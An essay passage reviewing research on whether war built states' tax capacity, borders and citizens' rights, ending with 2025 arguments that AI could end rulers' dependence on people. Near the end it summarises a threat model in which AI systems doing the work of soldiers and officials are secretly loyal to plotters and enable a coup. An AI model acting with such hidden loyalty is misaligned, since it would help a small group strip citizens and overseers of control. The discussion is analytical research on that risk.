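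They then looked at taxation in 17 European states, using revenue data largely from Karaman and Pamuk. They classed a state as more divided if it covered a large area, had an ethnically diverse population and occupied land that had belonged to many states in 1300. Before 1650, revenue per head, measured in days' wages, fell from one half-century to the next in 12.5 percent of cases among the more divided states and in none among the more united ones. After 1650, the figures were 33 percent and 12.5 percent.

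Before 1650, revenue grew less than average in both united and divided states when their neighbors were often at war. After 1650, revenue in united states with warring neighbors grew slightly more than average, while in divided ones it still grew less. This fits the model's more surprising prediction, that war can hold back taxation everywhere when money has little influence on who wins.

Most divided states fell behind but did not stop competing. Revenue was higher in both united and divided states in periods when money had more influence on battles, but the effect was about two and a half times as large in the united ones. Poland and the Ottoman Empire hardly responded. These comparisons rest on only 53 observations, 19 of them from divided states.

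Gennaioli and Voth tried to address reverse causation by predicting how often a country would fight from its neighbors' wars, excluding any it had joined. Wars predicted this way were associated with higher revenue, and the estimated effect on revenue measured in days' wages was about three times as large as in a simple comparison. But neighbors' wars were a rather weak predictor of a country's own, so the size of that estimate is unreliable. A neighbor's war might also change a country's tax revenue by disrupting trade. Gennaioli and Voth said they were checking whether the patterns fit their model and had not established what caused them.

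### Paying for war with foreign loans

The political scientist Didac Queralt argues in *Pawned States* (2022) that a ruler who can pay for a war without taxes may never build a tax service. According to Luis Schenoni's *Bringing War Back In*, Queralt accepts that nineteenth-century wars outside the main powers were bigger, longer and more frequent than people usually think. But he argues that these wars failed to strengthen states because rulers paid for so much of the fighting with foreign capital.

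Suppose a war costs 100. A ruler who pays for it out of taxes must raise all 100 during the war, and he may need assessors and collectors in every province. If he borrows abroad at 6 percent, he needs only 6 a year in interest, which customs duties at his main port might cover.

Britain backed its enormous loans with new taxes, so borrowing alone cannot be what weakens a state. A loan is more likely to replace taxation if the ruler can repay it from an easy source or get away with not repaying it. Philip II of Spain defaulted several times on short-term loans, typically from foreign bankers. Eloranta and Hoffman cite research finding that he could borrow again fairly soon after each default, and that lenders had expected the delays in repayment and charged him for the risk.

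Schenoni disputes that Queralt's argument applies to Latin America. He reports on the blog Broadstreet that military disputes between Latin American countries before 1914 did not increase foreign borrowing or customs revenue, and sometimes coincided with lower levels of both. Many governments had defaulted and could not borrow abroad, and naval blockades interrupted their trade. Their currencies lost value during these disputes, so he concludes that the governments taxed their own people through inflation.

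If he is right, foreign lenders did not cover most of the extra cost of these conflicts. But this is weak evidence that war built a tax system, because a government can print money without knowing what anyone owns or earns. The evidence also covers only Latin America, while Queralt's claim is about poorer and weaker countries worldwide.

### Victory and defeat in Latin America

Schenoni thinks that the outcome of a war matters more than the fighting. In his account, any government facing a serious war raises more troops and money. If it wins, the politicians and officials responsible gain prestige and can keep their new powers, but if it loses, they are disgraced and their opponents dismantle what they built.

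Schenoni's main example is Paraguay's war against Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870. Before the war, Paraguay had a more capable government than Argentina, and it nearly forced its enemies to give up after the battle of Curupaytí. It then lost the war and a large part of its population, but it survived as a state. He argues that Argentina's lead over Paraguay in state capacity developed mostly over the following decades.

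Latin America is a good place to test this idea because almost no state there disappeared, so the losers are still in the data. In the nineteenth century, the region also had nearly twice as many wars between states as Europe did. Schenoni compared revenue per head and miles of railway in the winners and losers before and after their wars. The two groups followed similar trends before the wars, but the losers fell behind afterward, and the gap lasted more than twenty years.

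This comparison assumes that luck decided many of the wars. If the winners were already becoming stronger, they might have pulled ahead even in peacetime, though winners and losers followed similar trends before the wars, which makes this less likely. A loser's revenue can also fall for reasons unrelated to disgraced politicians. Peru lost a nitrate-rich province to Chile in the 1880s, which would have hurt its finances under any government. Schenoni compared losers with winners, so his estimate measures how far they diverged but not what either would have collected without a war.

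His argument implies that studies can mislead if they count only how much countries fought. Suppose victory raises a country's revenue by 20 and defeat lowers it by 20. A study that includes both countries will find no average effect. If the winner has absorbed the loser, only the winner is left to study, and war will appear to have raised revenue by 20. Because many European states disappeared, studies of Europe may therefore exaggerate how much war raised revenue for the average country that fought.

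### When a foreign threat divides a country

Besley and Persson assumed that both domestic groups want external defense, and Gennaioli and Voth assumed that a foreign threat doesn't change how much local lords resist their ruler. In *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity*, Galindo-Silva (2020) dropped both assumptions. In his model, the opposition can support the government against an invader or use the threat to start a civil war.

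Mexico introduced a new direct tax during one foreign threat but not during another less than twenty years later. When Spain tried to reconquer the country in July 1829, Mexico's political factions temporarily stopped fighting. Congress gave President Vicente Guerrero extraordinary powers, and in September he introduced independent Mexico's first national income tax, which lasted only two years. But when Mexico was heading for war with the United States in the 1840s, General Paredes marched his reserve army to Mexico City to take power instead of defending the border. Rival units of the National Guard fought each other in the capital in 1847. The government raised money by mortgaging and selling Church property, and did not try to introduce new direct taxes.

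A government has more reason to build a tax service if it expects to be in office long enough to use it. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of losing power to a foreign enemy and a 30 percent chance of losing it to domestic opponents, which leaves a 65 percent chance of staying in power. A new threat then raises the foreign risk to 15 percent. The government's chance of staying in power rises to 75 percent if the opposition rallies behind it and the domestic risk falls to 10 percent, but drops to 45 percent if the opposition rebels and the domestic risk rises to 40 percent.

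Galindo-Silva's more surprising result is that, in this model, a foreign threat that unites the country increases taxation only if the group in office can keep enough of the revenue for itself. Suppose the tax service will bring in 100. If the group in office can keep all the money, the threat raises the value of the service to that group from 65 to 75, provided the opposition rallies. But if the constitution makes the two groups share the money equally, the group in office gets 50 whether or not it loses the next election, and only foreign conquest can take that away. An increase in the risk of conquest from 5 to 15 percent therefore lowers the value of the service from 47.5 to 42.5.

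He also found that 62 percent of countries that had a military dispute with another state between 1946 and 2000 also had a civil war. More than two thirds of civil wars took place within two years of such a dispute. But his data count even a display of force as a dispute, so some of these overlaps would occur by chance. For interstate wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, the figure was only about 12 percent. Civil wars may also cause disputes by tempting neighbors to intervene. The figures suggest that foreign and civil wars are related, but they do not show which caused the other.

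### When the claim holds

Frequent war alone does not explain why some states could tax so heavily. Eloranta and Hoffman report that taxes per head were much higher in western Europe than in seventeenth-century China or the Ottoman Empire, and that neither income nor how often each region fought explains the gap. They suggest that rulers of very large states had trouble supervising their officials, and that western European rulers gained from bargaining with representative assemblies. Gennaioli and Voth add that China and the Ottoman Empire faced nomads, against whom gunpowder was much less effective, so extra revenue brought them less military advantage.

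War is therefore most likely to increase a state's power to tax where money decides who wins and the ruler can overcome or bargain with the local elites who stand between him and the taxpayers. He must also have no easier source of funds, such as foreign loans that he can repay from customs or default on. His opponents at home must prefer him to the invader, and he must avoid a defeat that discredits the people who raised the taxes. England after 1688 met these conditions unusually well, and Poland did not. The evidence that internal divisions matter is fairly consistent, but it comes from a small number of European states. The evidence on defeat comes mostly from one continent in one century, but it suggests that even a country that taxed effectively during a war may lose much of that ability after being defeated.

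## Does war explain the size and survival of states?

A war can move a country's borders without improving its tax service. Tilly thought that expensive warfare favored large states, which absorbed smaller ones until national states held almost all of Europe. This claim combines three outcomes that need not occur together: some states gain territory, others disappear, and one type of state replaces the rest. For example, Prussia grew substantially when it took Silesia from the Habsburgs in the 1740s, but the number and types of states in Europe stayed the same.

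Two studies reach apparently opposite conclusions from nearly the same maps. Scott Abramson (2017), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, mapped European states from 1100 to 1790 and concluded that scholars had overrated war and underrated economic change. Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, matched his borders from 1490 onward to a list of 346 wars between states and concluded that war had been central to the expansion of European states.

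### How states can become both larger and smaller

Imagine a continent with an area of 100, divided equally among ten states. Some time later, eight states remain: three with areas of 40, 30 and 20, and five with areas of 2 each. The average area has risen from 10 to 12.5, but the median has fallen from 10 to 2.

Cederman and colleagues preferred a measure called territorial concentration. They squared each state's share of the total area and added the squares. The sum is the chance that two places picked at random belong to the same state, so it would be 1 if a single empire ruled everywhere. On the imaginary continent it rises from 0.10 to 0.29, much as it did in Europe.

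| Measure | Imaginary continent | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 10 to 8 | 263 to 215 (1490–1790) |
| Average size | 10 to 12.5 | About 33,000 to 71,000 km² (1400–1790) |
| Median size | 10 to 2 | About 15,100 to 290 km² (1100–1790) |
| Territorial concentration | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.09 to 0.23 (1490–1790) |

Abramson relied on the size of the typical state because a few giants distort the average. Cederman and colleagues relied on concentration because the tiny members of the Holy Roman Empire dominate a simple count. Testing Tilly's argument requires both measures, since he claimed that large states grew and that small ones lost out. By 1790, only the growth of large states is clearly visible.

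The result also depends on what counts as a state. Abramson counted any unit that could tax, had its own executive and was not under foreign military occupation. The German county of Nassau was one state until two brothers divided it in 1255. One half split into three in 1303, so one state had become four without any conquest. Half the states on Abramson's map in 1790 were smaller than modern Malta, and Tilly might not have counted many of them because his definition requires a "substantial territory".

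### How much territory came from war

Cederman and colleagues compared maps at five-year intervals to see which state had gained each piece of land and which had lost it. They called a gain war-related if the two states had fought on opposite sides at the time or just before. They counted all other gains from another state as peaceful, including purchases and inheritances.

Prussia made most of its territorial gains through war, as did Russia after the mid-sixteenth century. France gained somewhat more land peacefully than by war between 1490 and 1790, but it had already used war to expel the English and absorb large principalities. The Habsburgs were famous for marrying their way to power and acquired many of their core lands peacefully, but they took huge areas in the southeast from the Ottomans by war.

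These are all successful states, so Cederman and colleagues also examined every possible pair of states, for more than three million observations. The larger state in a pair tended to gain land from the smaller one, slowly in peacetime and much faster during a war between them. States that had already gained land through war were also likely to gain more. This remained true when they compared each pair only with itself at other times, which removes the influence of permanent differences such as geography. But when they compared each state's total gains with its own earlier record, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

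Conquest could pay for further conquest. During the Thirty Years' War, Sweden took so much from the German lands it occupied that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home. A ruler who instead acquired a province through a treaty of union usually had to respect its autonomy, so he could take less from it.

The method probably underestimates the effect of force, because a weak ruler who surrendered a province to avoid a war appears in the data as having lost it peacefully. It is unlikely to overestimate the effect, since peace treaties confirmed most of the war-related gains. It is harder to say whether war caused the growth or was simply how states that were already strong took what they wanted. Large states were more likely to start wars, and those that did usually won land. Tilly expected this, since he thought war and state growth reinforced each other, but it means the study cannot isolate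 the effect of war.

### Why large states disappeared more often

Abramson found that large states disappeared more often than small ones, the opposite of what we would expect if war eliminated small states. Among states that had lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. The disadvantage of being large did not change significantly between 1100 and 1790, even as cannon, new fortresses and standing armies spread.

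Cederman and colleagues explained much of this puzzle by separating war from peace. Small states disappeared far more often than large ones in wartime but less often in peacetime, when many states ended for reasons unrelated to war, such as dynastic unions in which one ruler inherited another's kingdom. A large state's disappearance is therefore not necessarily evidence that it was weak.

Small states could also be rich enough to defend themselves. In the fifteenth century, Venice collected 60 percent more revenue than France and more than twice as much as England. Towns that could not afford their own armies joined leagues. In 1385 the Swabian league of German towns raised more than 12,000 infantry and 1,200 cavalry. But about forty commissioners had to approve its battlefield maneuvers, and in 1388 the league lost at Döffingen to a smaller army of lords.

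Abramson thought that wealthy towns explained why so many small states formed. He divided Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometers and compared the number of states in each with its urban population, using records of about 2,200 towns. Squares with more townspeople had more states. But independence might also have helped towns grow. Because rulers could not control temperature, he predicted each square's urban population from how close its temperature was to the best one for growing cereals such as wheat.

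Abramson concluded by this method that doubling a square's urban population added about 0.4 to 0.9 of a state. These figures seem slightly too high. He measured population in logarithms, and if they were natural logarithms, a doubling would add about 0.3 to 0.6 of a state. That is still a large effect, since some squares had dozens of times as many townspeople as others.

The method fails if good wheat land encouraged small states other than through towns, such as by giving a country lord enough rent to defend his castle. Abramson replied that farmers sold most of their surplus in nearby towns, so a better climate for wheat should have increased the urban population. He also calculated that his result would remain statistically significant even if climate had a direct effect about a third as large as the one he estimated for towns.

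### What still conflicts with Tilly

Large states could grow by war while small, rich ones survived because this growth and survival mostly happened in different places. Outside Europe's belt of cities, the number of states began to fall in the early fifteenth century, and their average size began to rise about a hundred years later. Inside the belt, states continued to become more numerous and smaller. Tilly described roughly this pattern in his 1990 book.

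The timing fits his account less well. Tilly wrote that changes in warfare eventually made small size "a clear disadvantage" and blamed the armies and artillery of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries for the decline of the Italian city-states. If he was right, then after about 1500 small states should have become less likely to survive relative to large ones. Abramson found no such change. The finding that small states were more likely to disappear in wartime supports Tilly's mechanism, but it does not show that the danger increased as armies grew.

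Most of the decline in the number of states came after 1790. Napoleon's wars and the unifications of Germany and Italy reduced the number from 215 on Abramson's map to about 30 in Tilly's count for 1890, although the two counts use different definitions. Duck of Minerva's *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* (2021) sees no obvious problem for Tilly in the long survival of the small German states, since larger states eventually absorbed them. This is a fair defense of the claim that large states won in the end, but it gives up most of the claim that the military changes of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries decided the outcome.

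The trend has since reversed. In a second set of maps, which continues to 2003, territorial concentration stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century and reached about 0.37 during the Second World War. It fell to 0.17, roughly its level in the early seventeenth century, after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia collapsed. Cederman and colleagues suggest that nationalism and norms against conquest caused the reversal, and accept that Tilly's theory cannot explain the map of Europe after the early twentieth century.

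### Trade and mutual recognition

Neither study of borders explains why nearly every government today claims exclusive authority inside a fixed territory. In medieval Europe, emperors claimed authority over all Christians, and many northern cities owed allegiance both to a local lord and to a league of towns. Spruyt (2007), in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, argued that war alone cannot explain why these other forms of authority disappeared.

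He criticized Tilly's suggestion that kings displaced lesser lords because they were the most efficient protectors. If subjects cared only about protection, any capable warlord should have been able to replace a weak king, but this seldom happened, and dynasties were quite durable. If kings prevailed because they were already stronger than other lords, the theory assumes part of what it is supposed to explain.

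Spruyt instead emphasized the growth of trade. Merchants and craftsmen did not fit easily into a society of lords and peasants. They wanted uniform weights and measures, reliable coins, written law and clear property rights. Kings wanted much the same things because trade brought in revenue, so townspeople often had reason to support a king against local lords. But towns that were strong enough could govern themselves.

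Abramson's results support Spruyt's argument about self-governing towns, since urban growth went along with political fragmentation. They do not test his claim that towns elsewhere made alliances with kings. Spruyt's evidence for that claim is a set of historical examples, which show that kings and merchants had overlapping interests but not how much the alliance contributed to royal power.

Spruyt also doubted that competition alone was severe enough to leave only one type of state. Less efficient designs often survive in niches, as they do in biology. He thought that rulers also deliberately agreed to limit their jurisdictions, and that governments copied successful neighbors and preferred to deal with others like themselves. The Hanseatic League, an association of northern trading towns, suggests why a king might have preferred another king as a partner. The League could not force all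 its members to join its war against Denmark in 1360, and its harshest penalty for a town that refused to contribute money was expulsion. Its promises were therefore less reliable than those of a ruler who could make his towns obey.

Abramson found no sudden change in the kinds of states that survived after the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and historians of diplomacy have argued that the treaties did little to change how states treated one another. This is evidence against dating the mutual recognition of sovereign states to 1648, as many textbooks do, but not against Spruyt's view that rulers gave up universal claims gradually.

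### The Church as rival and model

Grzymala-Busse attributes the papacy's long campaign against the Holy Roman Emperors partly to fear of encirclement. The Hohenstaufen emperors, who ruled from 1138 to 1254, wanted to hold both northern Italy and Sicily, which would have surrounded the pope's lands. Pope Alexander III allied with the Lombard League of Italian cities against them, and Innocent IV raised an army. Spiritual punishments had proved unreliable. When Pope Gregory VII first excommunicated the German king Henry IV, in 1076, Henry's nobles began to desert him, but when Gregory excommunicated him again in 1080, the princes stayed loyal.

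The Church could afford such wars. Just before Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries, it held about a quarter of the land in England, while the crown held 6 percent. It also had the trained staff that kings lacked, so clerics wrote royal letters, kept accounts and served as judges, bringing the Church's methods with them. *Tilly Goes to Church* compares when central institutions such as chanceries, courts, regular taxation and national assemblies appeared in different parts of Europe. The Church had them as early as the eleventh century, and England developed many of its own in the twelfth. The Empire had none that worked for its whole territory until about 1500, later than Sweden or Poland. Grzymala-Busse's book *Sacred Foundations* develops the argument about borrowed institutions.

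A 2022 draft of *Tilly Goes to Church* reports that conflict with the papacy was more closely associated with political fragmentation and self-governing cities than wars between secular rulers were. However, popes chose their enemies, and the emperors they fought also claimed the richest cities in Europe, which by Abramson's reasoning might have broken away anyway. Grzymala-Busse replies that papal efforts came first and gave the cities their opportunity. But she also traces the first push toward self-government in Italy to the death of Emperor Henry III in 1056, which left a power vacuum for twenty years.

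If Grzymala-Busse is right, whether war consolidated a realm depended partly on whether a powerful outsider was paying to keep it divided.

### Weak states that nobody conquers

In Tilly's Europe, a ruler who neglected his army risked losing his country. Jeffrey Herbst pointed out in *War and the State in Africa* (1990) that most African rulers faced no such risk. Their governments were poor, short of trained staff and often weak outside the capital, yet by 1990 no independent African state had lost territory to another against its will. Tanzania invaded Uganda in 1979 to overthrow Idi Amin but did not annex it. Somalia tried to take part of Ethiopia in 1977 and Libya occupied part of Chad, but both failed after outside powers helped the defenders.

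Herbst attributed this stability mainly to an agreement among the new governments. In 1963 the Organization of African Unity declared any change to the inherited colonial borders illegitimate. Almost every government feared that one of its regions might secede, so each had a reason to respect its neighbors' borders if they respected its own. Nigeria and Zaire were large enough to threaten smaller countries, but both had faced secessions and became strong supporters of the rule. Eritrea and South Sudan have since become independent, but through secession, not conquest by a neighbor.

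Military weakness is probably part of the reason African states did not conquer each other, but it does not explain the case of South Africa, which could easily have taken Lesotho or Swaziland. South Africa intervened in neighboring countries to change their policies and left their borders alone.

Recognized borders let a state survive even if it cannot defend or govern all of its territory. Sørensen observes in *War, State-Making and the Third World* that sovereign statehood has become the dominant form of political organization, but that states still differ enormously in substance. The worldwide spread of the sovereign state is therefore poor evidence that it won a military contest everywhere.

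Herbst thought that without external threats, governments had less reason to build effective tax services and their populations had less reason to unite. He expected some states to remain permanently weak. In later work, which GSDRC summarizes, he argued that governments should stop assuming that colonial borders deserve universal respect. But weakening that rule would expose people in weak states to conquest, and European history does not suggest that strong states would soon replace the weak ones. After three centuries of frequent war, Europe in 1790 still had more than 200 states, and half of them were tiny.

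## Why rulers granted rights, and whether AI removes the reason

Tilly thought European rulers conceded rights mainly because they needed soldiers and money for war, and the people who supplied these could resist. In his account, a government with no threatening neighbors needs less of its people's money and military service, so it has less reason to give them anything in return.

### How resistance turned into rights

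Tilly noted in his 1985 essay that the rights, assemblies and courts people won by resisting limited how rulers could later fight and tax. Ordinary people won much more when part of the ruling class joined them. Many of the gentry turned against Charles I in the 1640s, and their revolt changed English political institutions far more than any Tudor rebellion had.

In his 1995 article *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere*, Tilly extended this argument to the rights of modern citizens. After about 1750, rulers increasingly replaced mercenaries with men from their own populations and imposed new taxes to pay them. People responded with everything from passive resistance to open rebellion. Governments answered with a mixture of force, persuasion and bargaining, and in the process built offices that dealt directly with every locality. Officials and residents came to have claims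 on each other that both sides could enforce, a relationship Tilly called citizenship.

Larger armies also became easier for civilians to control, which Tilly considered a wonderful irony. Soldiers from the local population found it harder to live by robbing their own countrymen, so governments housed and supplied them separately. The army then depended on legislatures for money and on civilian offices to manage its finances and supplies.

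### France in 1793

Early in the French Revolution, only "active" citizens, men of independent means who paid enough tax, could vote. In 1792, with France at war, the government dropped this restriction, largely on the ground that men who had to risk their lives for a government should help elect it. Wage earners without property could now vote if they swore to defend the nation and its constitution, although servants, vagabonds and criminals still could not. The National Guard, a militia that had admitted only active citizens, also began to admit poorer men.

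By the spring of 1793, France was fighting Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain, Holland and Sardinia. In March the government called for a large levy of troops, with a quota for each locality. A man with enough money could buy a replacement, and republican officials did not have to serve. Seysses, a village near Toulouse, was due to choose its recruits on April 8. The day before, an armed crowd gathered in the street and shouted that people should kill the "patriots", the supporters of the revolution, because the government was risking citizens' lives. The regional council ordered at least 200 National Guards to search the village for weapons and arrest the ringleaders, and made the residents pay for the operation. In western France, resistance to the levy grew into a civil war.

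The villagers of Seysses won no concessions by resisting. Nationally, the wider vote came before the levy, and the government granted it to rally support, not to satisfy rebels. French men lost the broad vote within a few years and did not regain it for good until 1848, although Napoleon conscripted huge armies in the meantime. A ruler who needed soldiers could therefore take them for years without sharing much power. Many conscripts deserted, however. Between 1798 and 1805, almost every *département* (administrative district) south of a line from La Rochelle to Lyon reported at least 30 percent of its conscripts missing.

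Tilly's mechanism fits the following century better. French people gained rights to associate, strike and campaign in elections while the state was requiring them to attend school, serve in the army and pay individually assessed taxes. This shows that rights and obligations grew together, but not that one caused the other.

Citizenship did not guarantee democracy either, since Mussolini and Hitler also stressed the bonds of citizenship. Tilly defined democracy by four conditions: citizenship is broad, citizens are fairly equal, the government must consult them about its policies and personnel, and it cannot treat them arbitrarily. He thought broad citizenship depended partly on recruiting soldiers at home. Binding consultation depended partly on civilian control of the army and on taxing the population instead of relying on export revenue.

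### What a ruler has to need

The mechanism requires a ruler to depend on people who can withhold something from him. A simple calculation shows how he might lose his reason to bargain. Suppose his subjects will pay T if they have an assembly, but without one he can collect only C by force, after paying his troops. He also has an income of R from elsewhere. The assembly would divert a share s of his whole budget to purposes he does not care about. He gains by granting it if

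(1 − s)(T + R) > C + R

Let T be 100, C be 40 and s be 30 percent. If the ruler has no other income, he keeps 70 with an assembly and 40 without one, so he grants it. If he also has a silver mine that brings in 200, he keeps 210 with an assembly and 240 without one, so he refuses. His subjects' cooperation is still worth an extra 60 to him, but the assembly now costs him 90 because it also has a say over the silver. He would refuse whenever the mine brought in more than 100.

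Cheaper coercion can have the same effect. If the ruler has no mine but learns to collect 75 by force, he refuses the assembly because it would leave him with only 70. A ruler with a mine could offer his subjects an assembly that controls their taxes but not the silver. His income from the mine would then not affect his choice, but the subjects would have much less control over the government.

Slantchev and Kravitz (2018), in *No Taxation Without Administration*, offer a different explanation of how resistance influences a ruler. In their model, no institution constrains the Crown, but the Crown does not know how wealthy its subjects are. A tax revolt is informative, especially if it is likely to fail, presumably because people who expect defeat and punishment would not rebel unless the tax was ruining them. The Crown can then tax them less without giving up any power. If many revolts worked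 this way, a ruler who could measure his subjects' wealth accurately would have less need to listen to them, even if he still needed their money.

### Armies and money from abroad

Tilly saw an important exception to the European pattern in client states, whose armies relied on a foreign power for weapons and training. Unlike an early modern European state, a client of the United States or the Soviet Union could neglect war, concentrate on controlling and taxing its own people, and still survive. If its patron also guaranteed its borders, the army could easily become more powerful than any other organization in the country, and its officers had a strong incentive to take over the government.

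Zaire fits this description well. Mobutu Sese Seko, an army officer, took power in a coup in 1965. When rebels invaded the province of Shaba in 1977 and 1978, Moroccan, French and Belgian troops helped save his government. He lost power in 1997, after the end of the Cold War had made him less useful to his Western backers.

South Korea is harder for Tilly's account to explain. The United States armed and defended it, and generals seized power there in 1961 and again in 1979–80, as he would have expected. But in 1987, mass protests forced the government to accept direct presidential elections. By then the government relied on millions of industrial workers, taxpayers and conscripts, so foreign support had not made it independent of its population. However, the United States also urged restraint, and the government was about to host the Olympics, so dependence on the population was not its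 only reason to concede.

Foreign aid may weaken the pressure to bargain in a similar way. *Statehood Without Capacity* (Spruk, 2026) models two factions that can form a unified government only if both agree. Each profits from the territory or patronage it already controls, and outside money reduces what they lose by staying divided. Spruk applies the model mainly to Palestine. The model shows that aid could have this effect even if donors mean well, but not how often it does. It is also more about why factions fail to build a state than about why rulers grant rights.

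Some European rulers also had income from outsiders. Tilly noted that Denmark profited from passing trade because of its position at the entrance to the Baltic. The king controlled the shipping tolls, so in 1625 Christian IV could use his own wealth to enter the Thirty Years' War against the wishes of his council of nobles. He lost, and the war ruined his finances. When he died in 1648, the nobles made his successor, Frederick III, accept strict limits on royal power. Frederick removed these limits in 1660 with the support of townspeople and clergy, so a king could also escape one group's demands by allying with another.

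### Oil and democracy

Oil provides a larger test, because a few foreign companies and workers can produce it and the government can fund itself from the proceeds. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He estimated that depending on oil exports as much as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did would lower a country's score on a 0-to-10 democracy scale by about 1.5 points.

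Ross found some support for three explanations of how oil might hinder democracy. Oil lets a government tax lightly and spend generously, which reduces demands for representation. It also pays for security forces. And it can make a country rich without the education and industrial jobs that help people organize. Only the first closely resembles Tilly's argument about taxes, although the second amounts to an increase in what a ruler can take by force.

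Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons. Saudi Arabia, for example, had an absolute monarch before it exported any oil. They compared countries with their own past, using records from as early as 1800, and found that greater reliance on natural resources did not make them more authoritarian. In many of their comparisons, greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

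Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that these long records obscure a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil, but governments then nationalized the industry and took far more of the money. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely after this change. Their explanation supports the argument about dependence, because oil frees a ruler from his subjects only if he receives the income. But the change affected many countries at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of everything else that happened in those years.

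Oil wealth may also make democracy less threatening to the rich. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that if a government can pay for public services out of oil revenue, voters have less reason to tax the rich, who then have less reason to support a coup. An important example for him was Venezuela before the late 1990s. A new source of income can therefore weaken both a ruler's reason to grant democracy and an elite's reason to oppose it.

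### The rise and decline of the mass army

Military technology has changed how many soldiers governments need. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They concluded that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, because trains could carry men to the front and keep them supplied. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike accurately from a distance made such armies less useful.

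Louis XIV's 400,000 soldiers were about 2 percent of the French population. During the First World War, France mobilized about 8 million men, roughly a fifth of its population. Onorato and colleagues found little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in the size of armies. That finding weakens any simple link between the mass army and the vote, since French men first gained a broad vote in 1792 and regained it in 1848, before France fought a major war by rail.

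The link between mass armies and taxes on the rich is stronger. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage examined twenty countries over two centuries. They found that governments raised top tax rates sharply when they mobilized large numbers of people for war, and that extending the vote alone did not have a similar effect. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Countries that stayed out of the First World War generally raised their top rates much less.

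Unlike Tilly, Scheve and Stasavage argued that people accepted heavy taxes on the rich as compensation for an unequal sacrifice, since the government was conscripting poor men while some rich men profited from the war. This argument could persuade voters and politicians even if soldiers never threatened to stop fighting. But it depended on the war requiring something from ordinary people. It lost much of its force once governments could fight without mass conscription, and Scheve and Stasavage thought this helped explain why top tax rates later fell.

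The decline of the mass army is also a partial test of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and cut its top rate of income tax from 70 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1988, but Americans kept the vote. This fits Tilly's reasoning, because the government still needed them as workers and taxpayers. The rights may also have lasted because people had become used to them and had courts and parties to defend them. We cannot tell from the American case which explanation is right, and the two lead to very different predictions about AI.

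### The argument that AI could end the dependence

Four works from 2025 make arguments about AI that resemble Tilly's account of bargaining. In its general form, the argument has five premises:

1. Rulers and owners of wealth respect other people's rights partly because they need those people's work, taxes, military service and obedience.
2. AI and robots will be able to do most of this work as well as people can, at lower cost.
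3. Governments and companies will use them instead of people.
4. The income and armed force that AI provides will not depend on the consent of most citizens.
5. Laws, elections, moral beliefs and popular resistance will not be strong enough to protect people whom nobody needs.

If all five are true, most people will lose their bargaining power and may then lose their rights.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use the comparison with oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A government funded by oil has little reason to pay for good schools, because educated workers contribute little to its income. Drago and Laine expect AI that can do most human work to have the same effect on states and companies. In the calculation about the silver mine, this is an increase in R. AI could go further than oil, because an oil state still needs people to serve as police and run its offices.

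Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, compares this future unfavorably with feudalism. A feudal lord could not grow his own food, so he needed peasants, a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, and tradition gave him obligations to them. Carvalho imagines a wealthy family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and spends the profit on food and servants, and the government taxes many of these transactions. If the family switched the factory to making robots that farm its land and clean its house, it would need neither workers nor customers, and the government would have no sales or wages to tax.

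Carvalho also thinks AI could reduce people's bargaining power. A student who sees an AI system write better programs than most people has less reason to learn programming. If many students give up, companies will find even fewer people who can compete with the system, and will automate more. He presents the worst version of this future as an unlikely but catastrophic risk.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not work without human participation. A company that keeps people in jobs AI does better may lose business to competitors, and a state that does so may fall behind its rivals. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, but together they could leave even owners and politicians unable to direct the systems they nominally control. This could happen without anyone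 intending it, as the formation of national states did in Tilly's account.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) are more concerned with deliberate seizures of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, they point out that taking over a country has so far required many people to cooperate. In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, for example, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a new government, but workers went on strike, many civil servants refused to follow orders, and the coup collapsed within days. AI systems that did the work of soldiers and officials might obey whoever controlled them, or be secretly loyal to him. A coup that relied on such systems could happen while most people still had jobs, because the plotters would need to replace only the people able to stop them.

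| Work | What people lose | Who ends up with power | Does anyone have to plan it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drago and Laine | Their value as workers and taxpayers | States and companies that control AI | No |
| Carvalho | Their value as workers and their ability to protest | A small economic and political elite | No, though the elite may later withdraw rights deliberately |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Their influence over the economy, culture and the state | Possibly no human group | No |
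| Davidson and colleagues | Their ability to refuse orders | A small group or one leader | Yes |

These differences affect what would count as a warning. Falling wages and tax receipts from work would support Drago and Laine's argument, but they would be weak evidence about the risk of a coup, which depends more on who can give orders to AI systems in the armed forces and government.

### How far AI has replaced people

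Governments and companies still depend heavily on human work. In OECD countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions provide about half of tax revenue, mostly from wages. Armies also need people. Drones came to cause a large share of the casualties in the war in Ukraine, but both sides still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

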